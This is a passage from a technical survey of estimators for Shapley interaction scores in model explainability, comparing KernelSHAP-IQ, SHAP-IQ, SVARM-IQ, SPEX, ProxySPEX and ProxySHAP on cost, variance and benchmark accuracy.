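| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 14 | consistent variant level with SVARM-IQ on pairs, slightly ahead on single words and triples |
| Images | ResNet18 | 14 | consistent variant ahead, inconsistent variant far from the exact scores |
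| Adult census | random forest | 14 | consistent variant among the best |
| Images | vision transformer | 16 | SVARM-IQ ahead on pairs, both variants ahead on single patches and triples |
| Synthetic games | sums of up to four-feature effects | 20 and 40 | both variants clearly ahead |

KernelSHAP-IQ's advantage was clearest on the tabular regression tasks and the synthetic games. On language and vision models, which people more often want to explain with interactions, SVARM-IQ matched or beat it for pairwise interactions in two of three cases.

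The synthetic games also make the inconsistent variant look better than it is. Each consists of 50 random effects among at most four features, with coefficients between 0 and 1. Effects of up to three features cause no bias in the pair scores, and an effect of four features shifts each of its pairs by a thirtieth of its coefficient. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the drawback had yet to appear with 20 and 40 features, but it could hardly have appeared in these games.

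For two of the benchmarks, they report how many model evaluations each method needed to reach a given mean squared error, averaged over ten runs.

| Benchmark and error | Consistent | Inconsistent | SVARM-IQ | SHAP-IQ | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, 0.002 | 75 | 50 | 130 | 180 | 195 |
| Housing, 0.001 | 85 | 70 | 170 | 240 | 600 |
| Film reviews, 0.001 | 2,800 | never | 2,800 | 5,500 | over 16,384 |
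| Film reviews, 0.0005 | 4,000 | never | 4,000 | 7,200 | over 16,384 |

On the housing data, the inconsistent variant needed the fewest evaluations. On the reviews, it never reached a squared error of 0.001, so the scores it converges to must typically differ from SII by more than 0.03, on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. Combinations of three or fewer words cause no such gap, so DistilBERT must respond to combinations of four or more words strongly enough to affect the pair scores.

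These budgets are large compared with the size of the games. The housing game has only 256 coalitions, so 85 evaluations is a third of that number, and permutation sampling used more than twice as many evaluations as there are coalitions. For the reviews, 2,800 evaluations is about a sixth of the 16,384 coalitions. Computing the exact scores would have taken three to six times as many evaluations. The saving would matter far more with 40 features, where exact enumeration is infeasible, but the only games of that size in the test are synthetic.

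Running time was a minor consideration. On the film reviews, the consistent variant and SVARM-IQ each took about 35 seconds for 2,800 model evaluations, and every method's running time grew in proportion to the number of evaluations.

Muschalik and colleagues, who include all five designers of KernelSHAP-IQ, ran a broader test on 100 games later the same year. The regression-based estimators did best at explaining single predictions, at explaining a model's uncertainty and at unsupervised feature importance. SVARM-IQ and its single-feature counterpart did best when the players were training examples, whole data sets or the members of an ensemble. The regressions were strongest where a coalition's value depends less on its size, and they lost accuracy when higher-order interactions dominated. This fits the result for training examples, since the value of a training set depends heavily on how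 many examples it contains.

KernelSHAP-IQ remained the most accurate method at large budgets until 2026, when Thies, Baniecki and colleagues reported lower errors at both small and large budgets in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Their method first fits a surrogate model that takes little compute.

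## How the cost grows with the number of features and the order

Interaction scores cost model evaluations, the computation that turns those evaluations into scores, and the effort of reading the result. All three grow with the number of scores. An explanation up to order k has one score for every group of up to k features:

| Features | Scores up to order 2 | Scores up to order 3 |
|---|---|---|
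| 14 | 105 | 469 |
| 30 | 465 | 4,525 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | about 167 million |

There are too many scores to read one by one when there are 5,050 of them, so in practice users look at the largest few. *SHAP-IQ* names the size of the output as an open problem, because practitioners need to process it further before they can use it. An estimator still has to find the largest scores, usually by estimating all of them.

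### What a dense regression needs

A dense regression has a column for every group, so each score in the table is an unknown. If the sample has fewer independent coalitions than unknowns, infinitely many sets of scores fit the sampled values equally well. KernelSHAP-IQ saves little by solving one order at a time, because most of the unknowns belong to the highest order. With 100 features and a maximum order of 2, 4,950 of the 5,050 unknowns are scores for pairs.

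Sampling coalitions in complementary pairs raises the minimum number needed, because a coalition and its complement together give only one equation for the pair scores. With 30 features, a sample made entirely of complementary pairs needs about 870 coalitions, although there are only 465 unknowns. With 100 features, it needs about 9,900.

Ordinary least squares with p unknowns takes about $mp^2$ multiplications. Since p grows as $n^k$, Thies and colleagues give the running time as $O(m\,n^{2k})$. For pairs among 100 features and a budget of 10,000 model evaluations, this is about 2.6 × 10¹¹ multiplications, or a few seconds on a processor that performs 10¹¹ per second. The model evaluations would still take most of the time, at 100 seconds if each takes 10 milliseconds.

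At order 3, the regression becomes the slower step. It takes about 13 hours and its matrix fills 222 gigabytes, while the minimum budget of 166,750 evaluations takes 28 minutes. For pairs among 1,000 features, the matrix fills 2 terabytes.

A regression also has to estimate the scores of all groups, even if the user wants the score of only one pair, because leaving out any column would distort the estimates for the others. The estimators in the next three subsections avoid the regression and can estimate scores for any selection of groups.

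### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling draws a random ordering of the features and adds them to the empty coalition one at a time. For SII, it computes the discrete derivative of features that are neighbours in the ordering, at the set of features that come before them. In the running example, the ordering 3, 4, 1, 2 gives a derivative of 0 for {3, 4}, 0 for {1, 4} and 16 for {1, 2}, and no information about the other three pairs.

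The score of a pair is its average derivative over the orderings in which the two features are neighbours. (Both *SHAP-IQ* and Fumagalli and colleagues print a formula that averages over all orderings and counts a zero when the features are apart. Taken literally, this would shrink every pair score by a factor of 2/n, the probability that two given features are neighbours.)

This method reuses evaluations very little. An ordering of n features has n − 1 neighbouring pairs and takes 2n − 2 evaluations besides the empty and full coalitions, so every two evaluations update a single pair. With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, each pair gets about 11 derivatives if there are 30 features and about one if there are 100. Coverage is worse for triples, because an ordering of 30 features updates only 28 of the 4,060.

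Each derivative is a good measurement, however, because the effects of single features cancel within it. The only noise is the variation in the pair's interaction from one coalition to another, such as between 4 and 16 for {1, 2} in the example. If a game has no effects above order 2, a pair's derivative is the same for every coalition, so one measurement per pair gives the exact score.

The version for the Shapley-Taylor index uses each ordering to update the estimate for every pair. With 30 features, each ordering requires evaluating 466 coalitions to update 435 pairs, or about one evaluation per update.

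### SHAP-IQ

SHAP-IQ uses every evaluation for every score. Writing out the discrete derivatives in an interaction index and collecting the terms for each coalition gives

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{s-r}\, w^s_{t-r}\,\big(v(T) - v(\varnothing)\big), \qquad r = |S \cap T|,$$

where $w^s$ are the weights that the index puts on derivatives. The value of a coalition thus enters the score of every group with a known weight, which depends only on the coalition's size and its overlap with the group. In the running example, v({1, 2}) = 6 contributes 2 to the SII score of {1, 2}, 2 to that of {3, 4} and −1 to each of the other four pairs.

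1. Evaluate all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes, by the same rule as KernelSHAP-IQ, and add up their contributions exactly.
2. Draw coalitions of the remaining sizes at random and evaluate v on each.
3. For each group, multiply the value by the group's weight and divide by the probability of drawing that coalition.
4. Average these terms over the sample and add the exact part.

The estimate is unbiased and consistent. Because it is a plain average, users can estimate its error from the spread of its terms. For single features and the Shapley kernel, *SHAP-IQ* proves that it equals Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP, and computing it this way doesn't require inverting a matrix.

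The noise comes from dividing by a small probability. In the running example, a budget of eleven covers the ten coalitions of sizes 0, 1, 3 and 4 and one random coalition of two features. The exact part of the score for {1, 2} is 6.67, and the true score is 8. If the random coalition is {1, 2}, the estimate is 18.67. If it is {1, 3} or {1, 4}, the estimate is 4.67, and otherwise it is 6.67. Over the six possible coalitions the estimates average to 8, but each is off by at least 1.33.

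Leaving out the random part gives 6.67 every time, which is biased but closer than the 18.67. *SHAP-IQ* found something similar on real models, where the version without random coalitions was more accurate when the scores up to order 4 were combined into k-SII.

The contributions of v({1, 2}) add up to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The same holds for any sampled coalition under SII and Shapley-Taylor, so random sampling changes how credit is divided among the pairs but not the total. The k-SII scores computed from these estimates therefore add up to the prediction. The top-order scores of Faith-Shap lack this property.

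### SVARM-IQ

SVARM-IQ also uses each evaluation for every score, but it sorts the evaluations into groups before averaging them. For a pair {i, j}, let $\bar v_{W,\ell}$ be the mean of v over the coalitions that contain exactly the members W of the pair and ℓ other features. Then

$$I_{\text{SII}}(ij) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{\ell=0}^{n-2} \big(\bar v_{ij,\ell} - \bar v_{i,\ell} - \bar v_{j,\ell} + \bar v_{\varnothing,\ell}\big).$$

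For each pair, every coalition counts towards exactly one of these means. In the running example, the coalition {1, 3} counts towards "both present, no others" for the pair {1, 3}, "only feature 1 present, one other" for {1, 2}, and "neither present, two others" for {2, 4}. The means do not depend on the index, so we can use the same sample to estimate SII, Shapley-Taylor and the top order of Faith-Shap, changing only the weights at the end.

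No evaluation is divided by a small probability, so the noise comes only from the variation of v within each mean. If v depends only on the number of features present, it does not vary within a mean, so one sample per mean gives exact scores. This probably explains why SVARM-IQ does well when the players are training examples. But a strong feature outside the pair is present in some coalitions of a mean and absent from others, which adds noise that a regression would remove.

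For pairwise SII, *SVARM-IQ* bounds the expected squared error by 2/m′ times the sum of the variances within the means, where m′ is the budget left after some preliminary evaluations, including one for every mean that the algorithm does not compute exactly. With 30 features there are 46,980 such means, so the bound does not apply to a budget of 10,000. The algorithm used in the experiments skips the preliminary evaluation of each mean and leaves a mean without samples at its starting value of zero. With a budget of 10,000, it would draw about 370 coalitions of two features and miss over 40% of the 435 pairs.

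Memory is also a limit, because the number of means is $2^k\binom{n}{k}(n-k+1)$. At 30 features this is about 50,000 for pairs and 900,000 for triples. At 100 features it is about 2 million for pairs and 127 million for triples.

The published tests of SVARM-IQ use at most 16 features. On a vision transformer with 16 image patches, SVARM-IQ used 5,000 evaluations (7.6% of all coalitions) and gave k-SII scores that were hard to tell from the exact ones by eye, while the estimates from permutation sampling were visibly wrong.

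### How the noise of reused samples grows with the order

Thies and colleagues derive how the variance of the SHAP-IQ estimator grows, though under the name of maximum sample reuse (MSR). They assume that the coalitions are independent draws, with a uniformly random size and then a uniformly random coalition of that size. They also assume that |v| never exceeds a bound M. For SII, the variance of the score of a group of k features is then at most of the order

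$$\frac{M^2 \log n}{m} \;\text{ for } k = 1, \qquad \frac{M^2\, n^{k-1}}{m} \;\text{ for } k \ge 2.$$

The hidden constants depend only on k. The rates cannot be improved for this estimator, because the game worth M on every coalition reaches them. All interactions in this game are zero, so the estimates are entirely noise.

That game is an odd worst case, since SHAP-IQ subtracts v(∅) and would solve it exactly. The rates still hold, because a game worth M on every coalition except the empty one has almost the same variance and does not become zero after the subtraction.

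Most of the growth comes from very few coalitions. For a pair among 100 features, the coalition containing only that pair has a weight of 1/99 in the pair's SII score, but each draw has a 1 in 499,950 chance of selecting it. A sample of 10,000 includes it about 2% of the time, and when it does, the estimate shifts by half the coalition's value. This coalition and its complement account for over 40% of the worst-case variance at both 30 and 100 features.

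Evaluating all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes removes this part, but this is feasible only when there are few enough of them. With 30 features, there are 932 coalitions of sizes 0 to 2 and 28 to 30. Evaluating them all and using the rest of a budget of 10,000 evaluations for random draws lowers the worst-case standard error (the typical size of the random error) from 0.089M to 0.060M. With 100 features, the coalitions of 2 and 98 features alone would take 9,900 evaluations.

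The growth with n comes from sharing one sample among all groups. Thies and colleagues show that if the sampling probabilities are proportional to the weights of a single group, the variance is at most $4^k M^2/m$, whatever the number of features. For a pair and m = 10,000, the standard error is then at most 0.04M. A user who needs only one pair is therefore better off drawing the sample for that pair.

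For the Banzhaf interaction index, including each feature with probability 1/2 gives the right probabilities for all groups at once, so the bound stays at $4^k M^2/m$ even when the groups share a sample. Under the theorem's uniform-size sampling, the bound would grow with √n.

### A budget of 10,000

The exact variance formula in the proof gives the worst-case standard error of a shared sample, and the number of unknowns shows whether a regression is possible at all. For SII and 10,000 evaluations, without the exact treatment of small and large coalitions:

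| Features | Order | Coalitions per unknown in a regression | Worst-case standard error of one score under sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 333 | 0.03M |
| 30 | 2 | 22 | 0.09M |
| 30 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.27M |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.03M |
| 100 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.15M |
| 100 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.76M |

For pairs among 30 features, the regression has plenty of data. As with Banzhaf values, its noise comes only from the residual of the fit, whereas SHAP-IQ's noise comes from all of v. If the model's output lies between −1 and 1, an error of 0.09 would hide most of the 435 pairs but leave the strongest visible.

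Both approaches perform poorly for pairs among 100 features. The regression has twice as many coalitions as unknowns, but with complementary sampling this is barely enough for a unique solution. With so few extra coalitions, the fit absorbs higher-order effects in the sampled values, which distorts the scores. For triples among 100 features, the regression has no unique solution, and the sampling error can approach the size of the largest output.

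Sampling estimators return an unbiased score at any budget, but this helps little when the noise exceeds the signal. At 500 evaluations and 100 features, the worst-case standard error for a pair is 0.67M. Regression is usually better once the budget is well above the number of unknowns. For Faith-Shap on models with 14 features, *SHAP-IQ* and *SVARM-IQ* report that regression had lower errors than their own methods. In the benchmark of Thies and colleagues, KernelSHAP-IQ was the most accurate method for pairs on three data sets with 33 to 36 features at large budgets, but it was feasible in fewer settings as the number of features grew.

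Regression is not always more accurate than sampling, even with a large budget. On synthetic games with 30 features, *SHAP-IQ* estimated the pair scores of Faith-Shap more accurately than regression did. Each game was a sum of 50 effects on groups of any size up to 30 features, and many of these effects needed ten or more features at once. Pairs can explain little of such a game, so the regression probably had almost as much noise as the sampling estimator.

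With hundreds of features, an estimator needs stronger assumptions about the game, for example that only a few interactions matter or that a fast surrogate can approximate the model.

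## Sparse fits and tree surrogates for many features

A regression on all pairs among 1,000 features needs more than half a million evaluations. Methods for inputs of this size assume that only a few interactions matter and use their evaluations to find them. Some search directly for a short list of large coefficients. Others fit a fast proxy model, usually a sum of decision trees, and compute the scores from it.

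### The Fourier basis

The direct search does not use Möbius coefficients. It uses the game's Fourier coefficients, also called Walsh coefficients. Each group T has a function that equals +1 on coalitions containing an even number of T's members and −1 on the rest. Every game is a weighted sum of these functions:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

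The coefficient F(T) is half the difference between the mean of v over the "even" coalitions and its mean over the "odd" ones. In the running example, v averages 0 without feature 1 and 5.5 with it, so F({1}) = −2.75. The other coefficients are 2.75 for the empty group; −1.75 for {2} and −0.75 for each of {3} and {4}; 1.75 for {1, 2} and 0.75 for each other pair; −0.75 for each triple; and 0.75 for the full set.

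*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) lists formulas that turn these coefficients into the usual indices. Here s is the size of the group S, and r and t are the sizes of the larger groups R and T.

| Score of S | Formula | Feature 1 | Pair {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | $(-2)^s F(S)$ | 5.5 | 7 |
| SII | $(-2)^s \sum_{R \supseteq S,\; r-s \text{ even}} F(R)/(r-s+1)$ | 7 | 8 |
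| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | $(-2)^s \sum_{T \supseteq S,\; t \le 2} F(T)$ | −1 | 7 |
| Möbius coefficient | $(-2)^s \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T)$ | 2 | 4 |

A Banzhaf interaction is a single rescaled Fourier coefficient. For single features, the SII row gives the Shapley value, which depends only on the coefficients of groups of odd size. (The summary table in *SPEX* omits the factor −2 for Shapley values, but the appendix includes it.) A method that has found the important Fourier coefficients can therefore compute any of these indices without evaluating the model again.

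The Fourier basis is also less sensitive to noise than the Möbius basis. Suppose every value of v carries independent noise with variance σ². A Möbius coefficient of a group of ten is a sum of 1,024 values with alternating signs, so its noise has variance 1,024σ². A Fourier coefficient is an average, which reduces the noise. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for sparse Möbius coefficients failed in practice because those coefficients amplify noise.

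The drawback is that a game can be sparse in one basis and dense in the other. The running example has three non-zero Möbius coefficients and sixteen non-zero Fourier coefficients. An effect that needs $s$ features to be present together spreads evenly over $2^s$ Fourier coefficients, each $1/2^s$ of the effect's size. This does little harm for pairs and triples, but an effect of twenty features becomes about a million tiny coefficients that no sparse search will find.

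### SPEX: coded sampling

SPEX chooses its coalitions so that it can find both the size and the group of each of a few large Fourier coefficients. The first term of the running example, v(S) = 2 if S contains feature 1 and 0 otherwise, has only two non-zero coefficients, 1 for the empty group and −1 for {1}.

The empty coalition has value 0 and {1} has value 2. Half the difference, (0 − 2)/2 = −1, is the sum of the coefficients of all eight groups that contain feature 1. If only one of these coefficients is large, the sum gives its value but doesn't show which group it belongs to. Adding feature 2 to both coalitions again gives values of 0 and 2, so half the difference is still −1. The sign would have flipped if the group with the large coefficient contained feature 2. Adding feature 3 or feature 4 instead doesn't flip the sign either, so the group is {1}.

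The full method works on the same principle:

1. Draw eight random sets of features and combine them in all 256 ways, where combining two sets keeps the features that are in exactly one of them.
2. Evaluate v on these 256 coalitions and take their Fourier transform. This sorts all $2^n$ groups into 256 bins and returns the sum of the coefficients in each bin.
3. Repeat with a fixed set of features flipped in every coalition, and record which bins change sign.
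4. Decode each bin's pattern of signs into the group responsible.
5. Do all this for three independent draws of the eight sets. Subtract each coefficient found from the bins it falls into, and decode again until nothing new appears.

Flipping one feature at a time would take n repetitions. SPEX instead chooses the flips using a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. About $t \log_2 n$ flips are enough to identify a group of up to t features, and the code tolerates some wrong signs caused by small coefficients in the same bin. Kang and colleagues set t = 5 because most of the important groups have fewer than five members.

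The budget is about $3 \cdot 256 \cdot 5 \log_2 n$ evaluations. This is 21,504 for 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 features, so it only doubles while the number of features grows more than fiftyfold. For 14 features or fewer, evaluating every coalition takes less computation.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on film reviews, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two question-answering sets, HotpotQA and DROP. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two datasets. They measured faithfulness as R², the share of v's variance over uniformly random coalitions that a fit explains, and estimated it on 10,000 fresh coalitions per input. The additive column shows the better of LIME and a Banzhaf regression.

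| Task | Features | Coefficients found | SPEX | Additive fit | Faith-Banzhaf (highest feasible order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
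| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

The main evidence for sparsity in language models is that, for reviews of more than a thousand words, 82 coefficients explain more of the variance than an additive fit with a coefficient for every word. Where a dense regression was feasible, though, it came close to SPEX or beat it, so SPEX's advantage is that it can handle more features, not that it is more accurate. Kang and colleagues suggest that a refined version would run a penalised regression on all small groups whenever n is low enough.

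The number of coefficients found falls from 209 to 82 as reviews get longer, probably because the weaker ones are lost in the noise rather than because the model uses fewer interactions on longer texts. The number of bins stays the same, so many more groups fall into each. The table shows that a short list of coefficients explains much of the model's behaviour, but the remaining 29% of the variance on the longest reviews may still include interactions.

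Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail when the game is not sparse, and they leave its theoretical analysis to future work. They also acknowledge that tens of thousands of evaluations may be too many for a slow model.

### ProxySPEX: boosted trees and hierarchy

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) needs fewer model evaluations because it also assumes that when an interaction is important, smaller interactions among the same features tend to be important too. For example, if {1, 2, 3} has a large Fourier coefficient, then {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} should tend to have large ones too.

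To test this, they list the groups with the k largest coefficients in a game. For each group, they compute the share of its members whose removal gives another group on the list, then average these shares to get the game's rate. In the running example, the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, so the rate is 100%. On 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate stayed above 80% for every k they tried.

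The figure is less striking than it looks, because a single feature counts as fully hierarchical whenever the empty group is on the list, so a list with many single features automatically scores high. The Fourier basis also produces hierarchy. An effect that requires several features at once has coefficients of equal size on all subsets of those features, so any game made of a few such effects will look hierarchical. The algorithm relies only on the pattern holding, whatever its cause.

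Hierarchy suits gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees leave. A tree grows one split at a time, so it finds the interaction of features 1 and 2 by first splitting on feature 1 and then, among the coalitions that contain it, on feature 2. Because the tree chooses splits greedily, the first one must already reduce the error. In a game worth 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, splitting on either feature alone does not reduce the error. SPEX does not need hierarchy, so it would easily find that game's only large interaction.

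ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Draw coalitions uniformly at random and evaluate v on each.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict v from which features are present, choosing the settings by cross-validation.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly, and keep the largest ones.
4. Refit the kept coefficients to the sampled values by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.
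5. Convert the coefficients to the index the user wants.

In step 3, a leaf at depth d depends on at most d features, so it affects at most $2^d$ coefficients. A tree with $2^d$ such leaves therefore affects at most $4^d$ coefficients. On sentiment and image-caption data, about 200 coefficients gave the same faithfulness as the full set.

The tests covered film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and image–caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. Butler and colleagues set the budget at $\alpha\, n \log_2 n$ evaluations with α between 2 and 8, or 9,216 to 36,864 evaluations for 512 words. Averaged over the data sets, ProxySPEX's faithfulness was about 15% to 25% higher than that of an additive fit with a lasso penalty. As the budget grew, the additive fit stopped improving, while ProxySPEX kept improving. SPEX matched the additive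 fit only near the top of the budget range.

On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness as SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations. It ran only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for the image–text model CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

### What a sparse fit can miss

A sparse fit can be highly faithful and still miss many small interactions. In a game with 100 features where each of the 4,950 pairs adds 0.01 when both members are present, and there are no other effects, the full coalition is worth 49.5. Each feature has a Fourier coefficient of −0.2475 and each pair has one of 0.0025, so the pairs account for only 0.5% of the variance. An additive fit explains the other 99.5%, and a sparse method would report that fit and set every pair to zero.

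The single-feature scores are right, at 0.495 each, but the fit predicts 37.1 for the full coalition, a quarter too low. The pairs barely matter in coalitions of about 50 features, where R² puts nearly all its weight, but they matter a lot for the complete input, which the user wants to explain. A dense regression on pairs would recover this game exactly, but it needs at least 5,051 evaluations.

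Truncation also affects the scores. If we keep only the four largest Fourier coefficients of the running example, the fit explains 67% of the variance, but its Shapley values are 5.5, 3.5, 0 and 0, whereas the true values are 7, 5, 3 and 3. More samples do not remove this error as long as the fit keeps only four coefficients.

### RegressionMSR: correcting the proxy

Semivalues are additive over games, so the scores of v equal the scores of any proxy f plus the scores of the residual v − f. RegressionMSR, from Witter and colleagues, computes the proxy's scores exactly and estimates the residual's scores from the sample:

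$$\tilde\theta_i = \theta_i(f) + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{S \text{ sampled}} \big(v(S) - f(S)\big)\, \frac{w_{|S|-1}\,[i \in S] - w_{|S|}\,[i \notin S]}{q(S)},$$

where q(S) is the probability of drawing S. The second term is maximum sample reuse (MSR) applied to the residual.

Suppose the proxy for the running example is a tree that splits on feature 1 and then on feature 2. It predicts 0 when feature 1 is absent, 2 when feature 1 is present without feature 2, and 9 when both are present. The 9 is the mean of the game's values on the four coalitions that contain both features, which are 6, 6, 6 and 18. The tree's Shapley values are 5.5, 3.5, 0 and 0, the same as for the truncated fit above. The residual is −3 on {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, 9 on the full coalition and 0 elsewhere. Its Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 3, and adding them to the tree's gives the true values 7, 5, 3 and 3.

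We estimate these last four numbers from the sample, with some noise that scales with the squared residuals. The squared residuals sum to 108 here, whereas the squared values of v, which the noise of plain MSR depends on, sum to 448.

With a linear proxy and Shapley values, the correction is exactly zero, and RegressionMSR coincides with Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that draws every coalition size equally often. With trees, the correction changes the estimate. Using the same sample to fit and correct the trees gives a consistent but slightly biased estimate, because trees overfit their training points and the residuals there are too small. Cross-fitting removes this bias by dividing the sample into parts and correcting each fit on the part it has not seen.

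On eight data sets, with 10 to 640 evaluations per feature, Witter and colleagues report average errors for Shapley values up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. For other semivalues, the largest gain over the best earlier estimator was 390-fold. These gains require enough data to fit good trees, and with few evaluations per feature the tree version was less accurate than KernelSHAP. In their comparison, ProxySPEX was more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five evaluations per feature but less accurate at larger budgets, where its uncorrected bias becomes noticeable.

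### Exact interaction scores from trees

RegressionMSR covers only single features. Extending it to groups of features requires the interaction scores of a sum of trees. ProxySPEX computes these scores from Fourier coefficients, but the number of coefficients can grow as $4^d$ with tree depth $d$, so it has to truncate them. In ProxySHAP, Thies and colleagues compute the scores directly.

A coalition reaches a given leaf if it contains every feature in some set R and none in another set L. Multiplying out the conditions "not in L" turns the leaf into a short list of Möbius coefficients. For every subset A of L, the group $R \cup A$ has the coefficient $(-1)^{|A|} c$, where c is the leaf's prediction. Let $q^s_t$ be the share of a t-feature group's coefficient that an index gives to a subset of s features, so $1/(t-s+1)$ for SII and $1/2^{t-s}$ for the Banzhaf interaction index. If S lies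 within $L \cup R$, the leaf adds

$$c \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-u} (-1)^{i+u} \binom{\ell-u}{i}\, q^s_{i+u+r}, \qquad \ell = |L|,\; r = |R|,\; u = |S \cap L|,$$

to the score of S. Otherwise it adds nothing. The sum depends only on four counts, so the algorithm can score a group in one pass over the leaves.

In the small tree above, the leaf with prediction 2 has R = {1} and L = {2}, and the leaf with prediction 9 has R = {1, 2}. They contribute −2 and 9 to the SII score of {1, 2}, so the tree's score is 7. Adding the residual's score of 1 gives the true score of 8.

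Across nine data sets, this extraction ran from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than the Fourier route, except on some trees of depth 3, where the Fourier route could be slightly faster for triples. It covers ten indices, including Shapley-Taylor, k-SII, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf.

Two features can have a non-zero pair score only if they occur on the same path of some tree. XGBoost builds 100 trees of depth 6 by default, so at most 96,000 of the about 1.6 million pairs among 1,776 features can have non-zero scores. The proxy is therefore sparse without any penalty, so it stays feasible at this size.

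### When the correction helps

ProxySHAP can add the MSR correction for groups of features, as RegressionMSR does for single features. For groups, unlike for single features, the correction often makes the scores worse. Its noise grows as $n^{k-1}/m$ for groups of k features, as the variance bound for reused samples implies.

With 100 features, for example, the tree proxy scores most of the 4,950 pairs exactly zero, which is nearly right for most pairs. The correction replaces each of these zeros with a small random number. Summed over thousands of pairs, this noise can easily exceed the bias that the correction removes from the few pairs that matter.

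Thies and colleagues compared the error with and without the correction on 32 tabular data sets. For pairs under SII, the correction reduced the error with up to 90 features if the budget was large. For the Banzhaf interaction index, it stopped helping at about 35 features with 35,000 evaluations. For triples, it increased the error above 30 features, even at large budgets. They recommend the correction below 30 features, or when the budget is far larger than $n^{k-1}$.

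The budget must be far larger than $n^{k-1}$. For triples among 31 features, $n^{k-1}$ is 961, and a budget of 10,000 is still not enough. The rule also does not account for the quality of the proxy, although the noise is proportional to the squared residuals. A user could estimate the spread of the MSR terms from the sample and skip the correction where the spread is larger than the correction. This check would be somewhat too optimistic if the trees were fitted on the same sample.

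ProxySHAP uses the whole sample for both fitting and correction. Splitting the sample between the two steps gave worse results because each step had less data. This test does not show whether cross-fitting, which uses every evaluation for both steps in turn, would help.

### ProxySHAP's evaluation and the tree objection

Thies and colleagues evaluated ProxySHAP on 54 data sets, explaining 30 inputs from each and measuring the relative squared error of the scores. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ across most data sets and budgets, often by orders of magnitude. The main exception was that KernelSHAP-IQ had lower errors on pairs at large budgets on three mid-sized data sets.

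The comparison with ProxySPEX was not entirely even. To give every method the same trees, Thies and colleagues ran ProxySPEX with XGBoost's default settings, although tuning the trees is part of that method. They also kept its usual cutoff, which retains only the largest Fourier coefficients that together make up 95% of the total squared size. As they raised the cutoff, ProxySPEX's scores moved towards ProxySHAP's. Much of the gap between the uncorrected versions of the two methods therefore seems to come from truncation, which exact extraction makes unnecessary.

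Tuning also matters for ProxySHAP. A search over 200 configurations lowered its error substantially but took a lot of computation. The best configurations for games with many features tended to have about 2,000 shallow trees. Thies and colleagues therefore fixed the setting at 2,000 trees of depth 3, which beat the default at every budget on the data sets with more than 1,000 features. The same setting did not improve ProxySPEX.

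A sceptic can object that a tree proxy has an unfair advantage when the explained model is itself made of trees. The data sets divide as follows:

| Explained model | Data sets | Features |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (a pretrained transformer for tables) | 22 | 12–25 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost or LightGBM) | 24 | 30–1,776 |
| Image and language networks | 6 | 14–25 |
| Graph neural networks | 2 | 25 and 35 |

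Thies and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that ProxySHAP keeps its lead on non-tree models, CLIP and synthetic games. This is a good answer for small games, because 30 of the 54 data sets involve non-tree models.

It is much weaker for large games, because the model being explained is a tree model in every data set with more than 35 features. These games are exactly sums of trees over coalitions, which is the class of functions that the proxy fits. Each game replaces absent features with values from 50 background rows and averages the predictions. For one background row, a split in the model drops out if it sends the input and the row the same way, and otherwise becomes a split on whether the feature is present. Averaging over the rows still gives a sum of trees.

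The synthetic games, with 70 and 90 features, do not settle the question either. Each is a sum of only 10 or 30 effects, so it is sparse by construction. Each effect requires all members of some group, and a single path of a tree can represent it.

There is some evidence against a strong tree advantage. A linear proxy, a regression with columns for groups, was sometimes more accurate than the tree proxy for Banzhaf pair scores, even on the Communities and Crime data, where the explained model is XGBoost. But the results beyond 1,000 features come from only three data sets, and the explained model is LightGBM in all of them. These results show that ProxySHAP runs at that size and works for trees. Its accuracy for a language model with 1,000 input words is still unknown.

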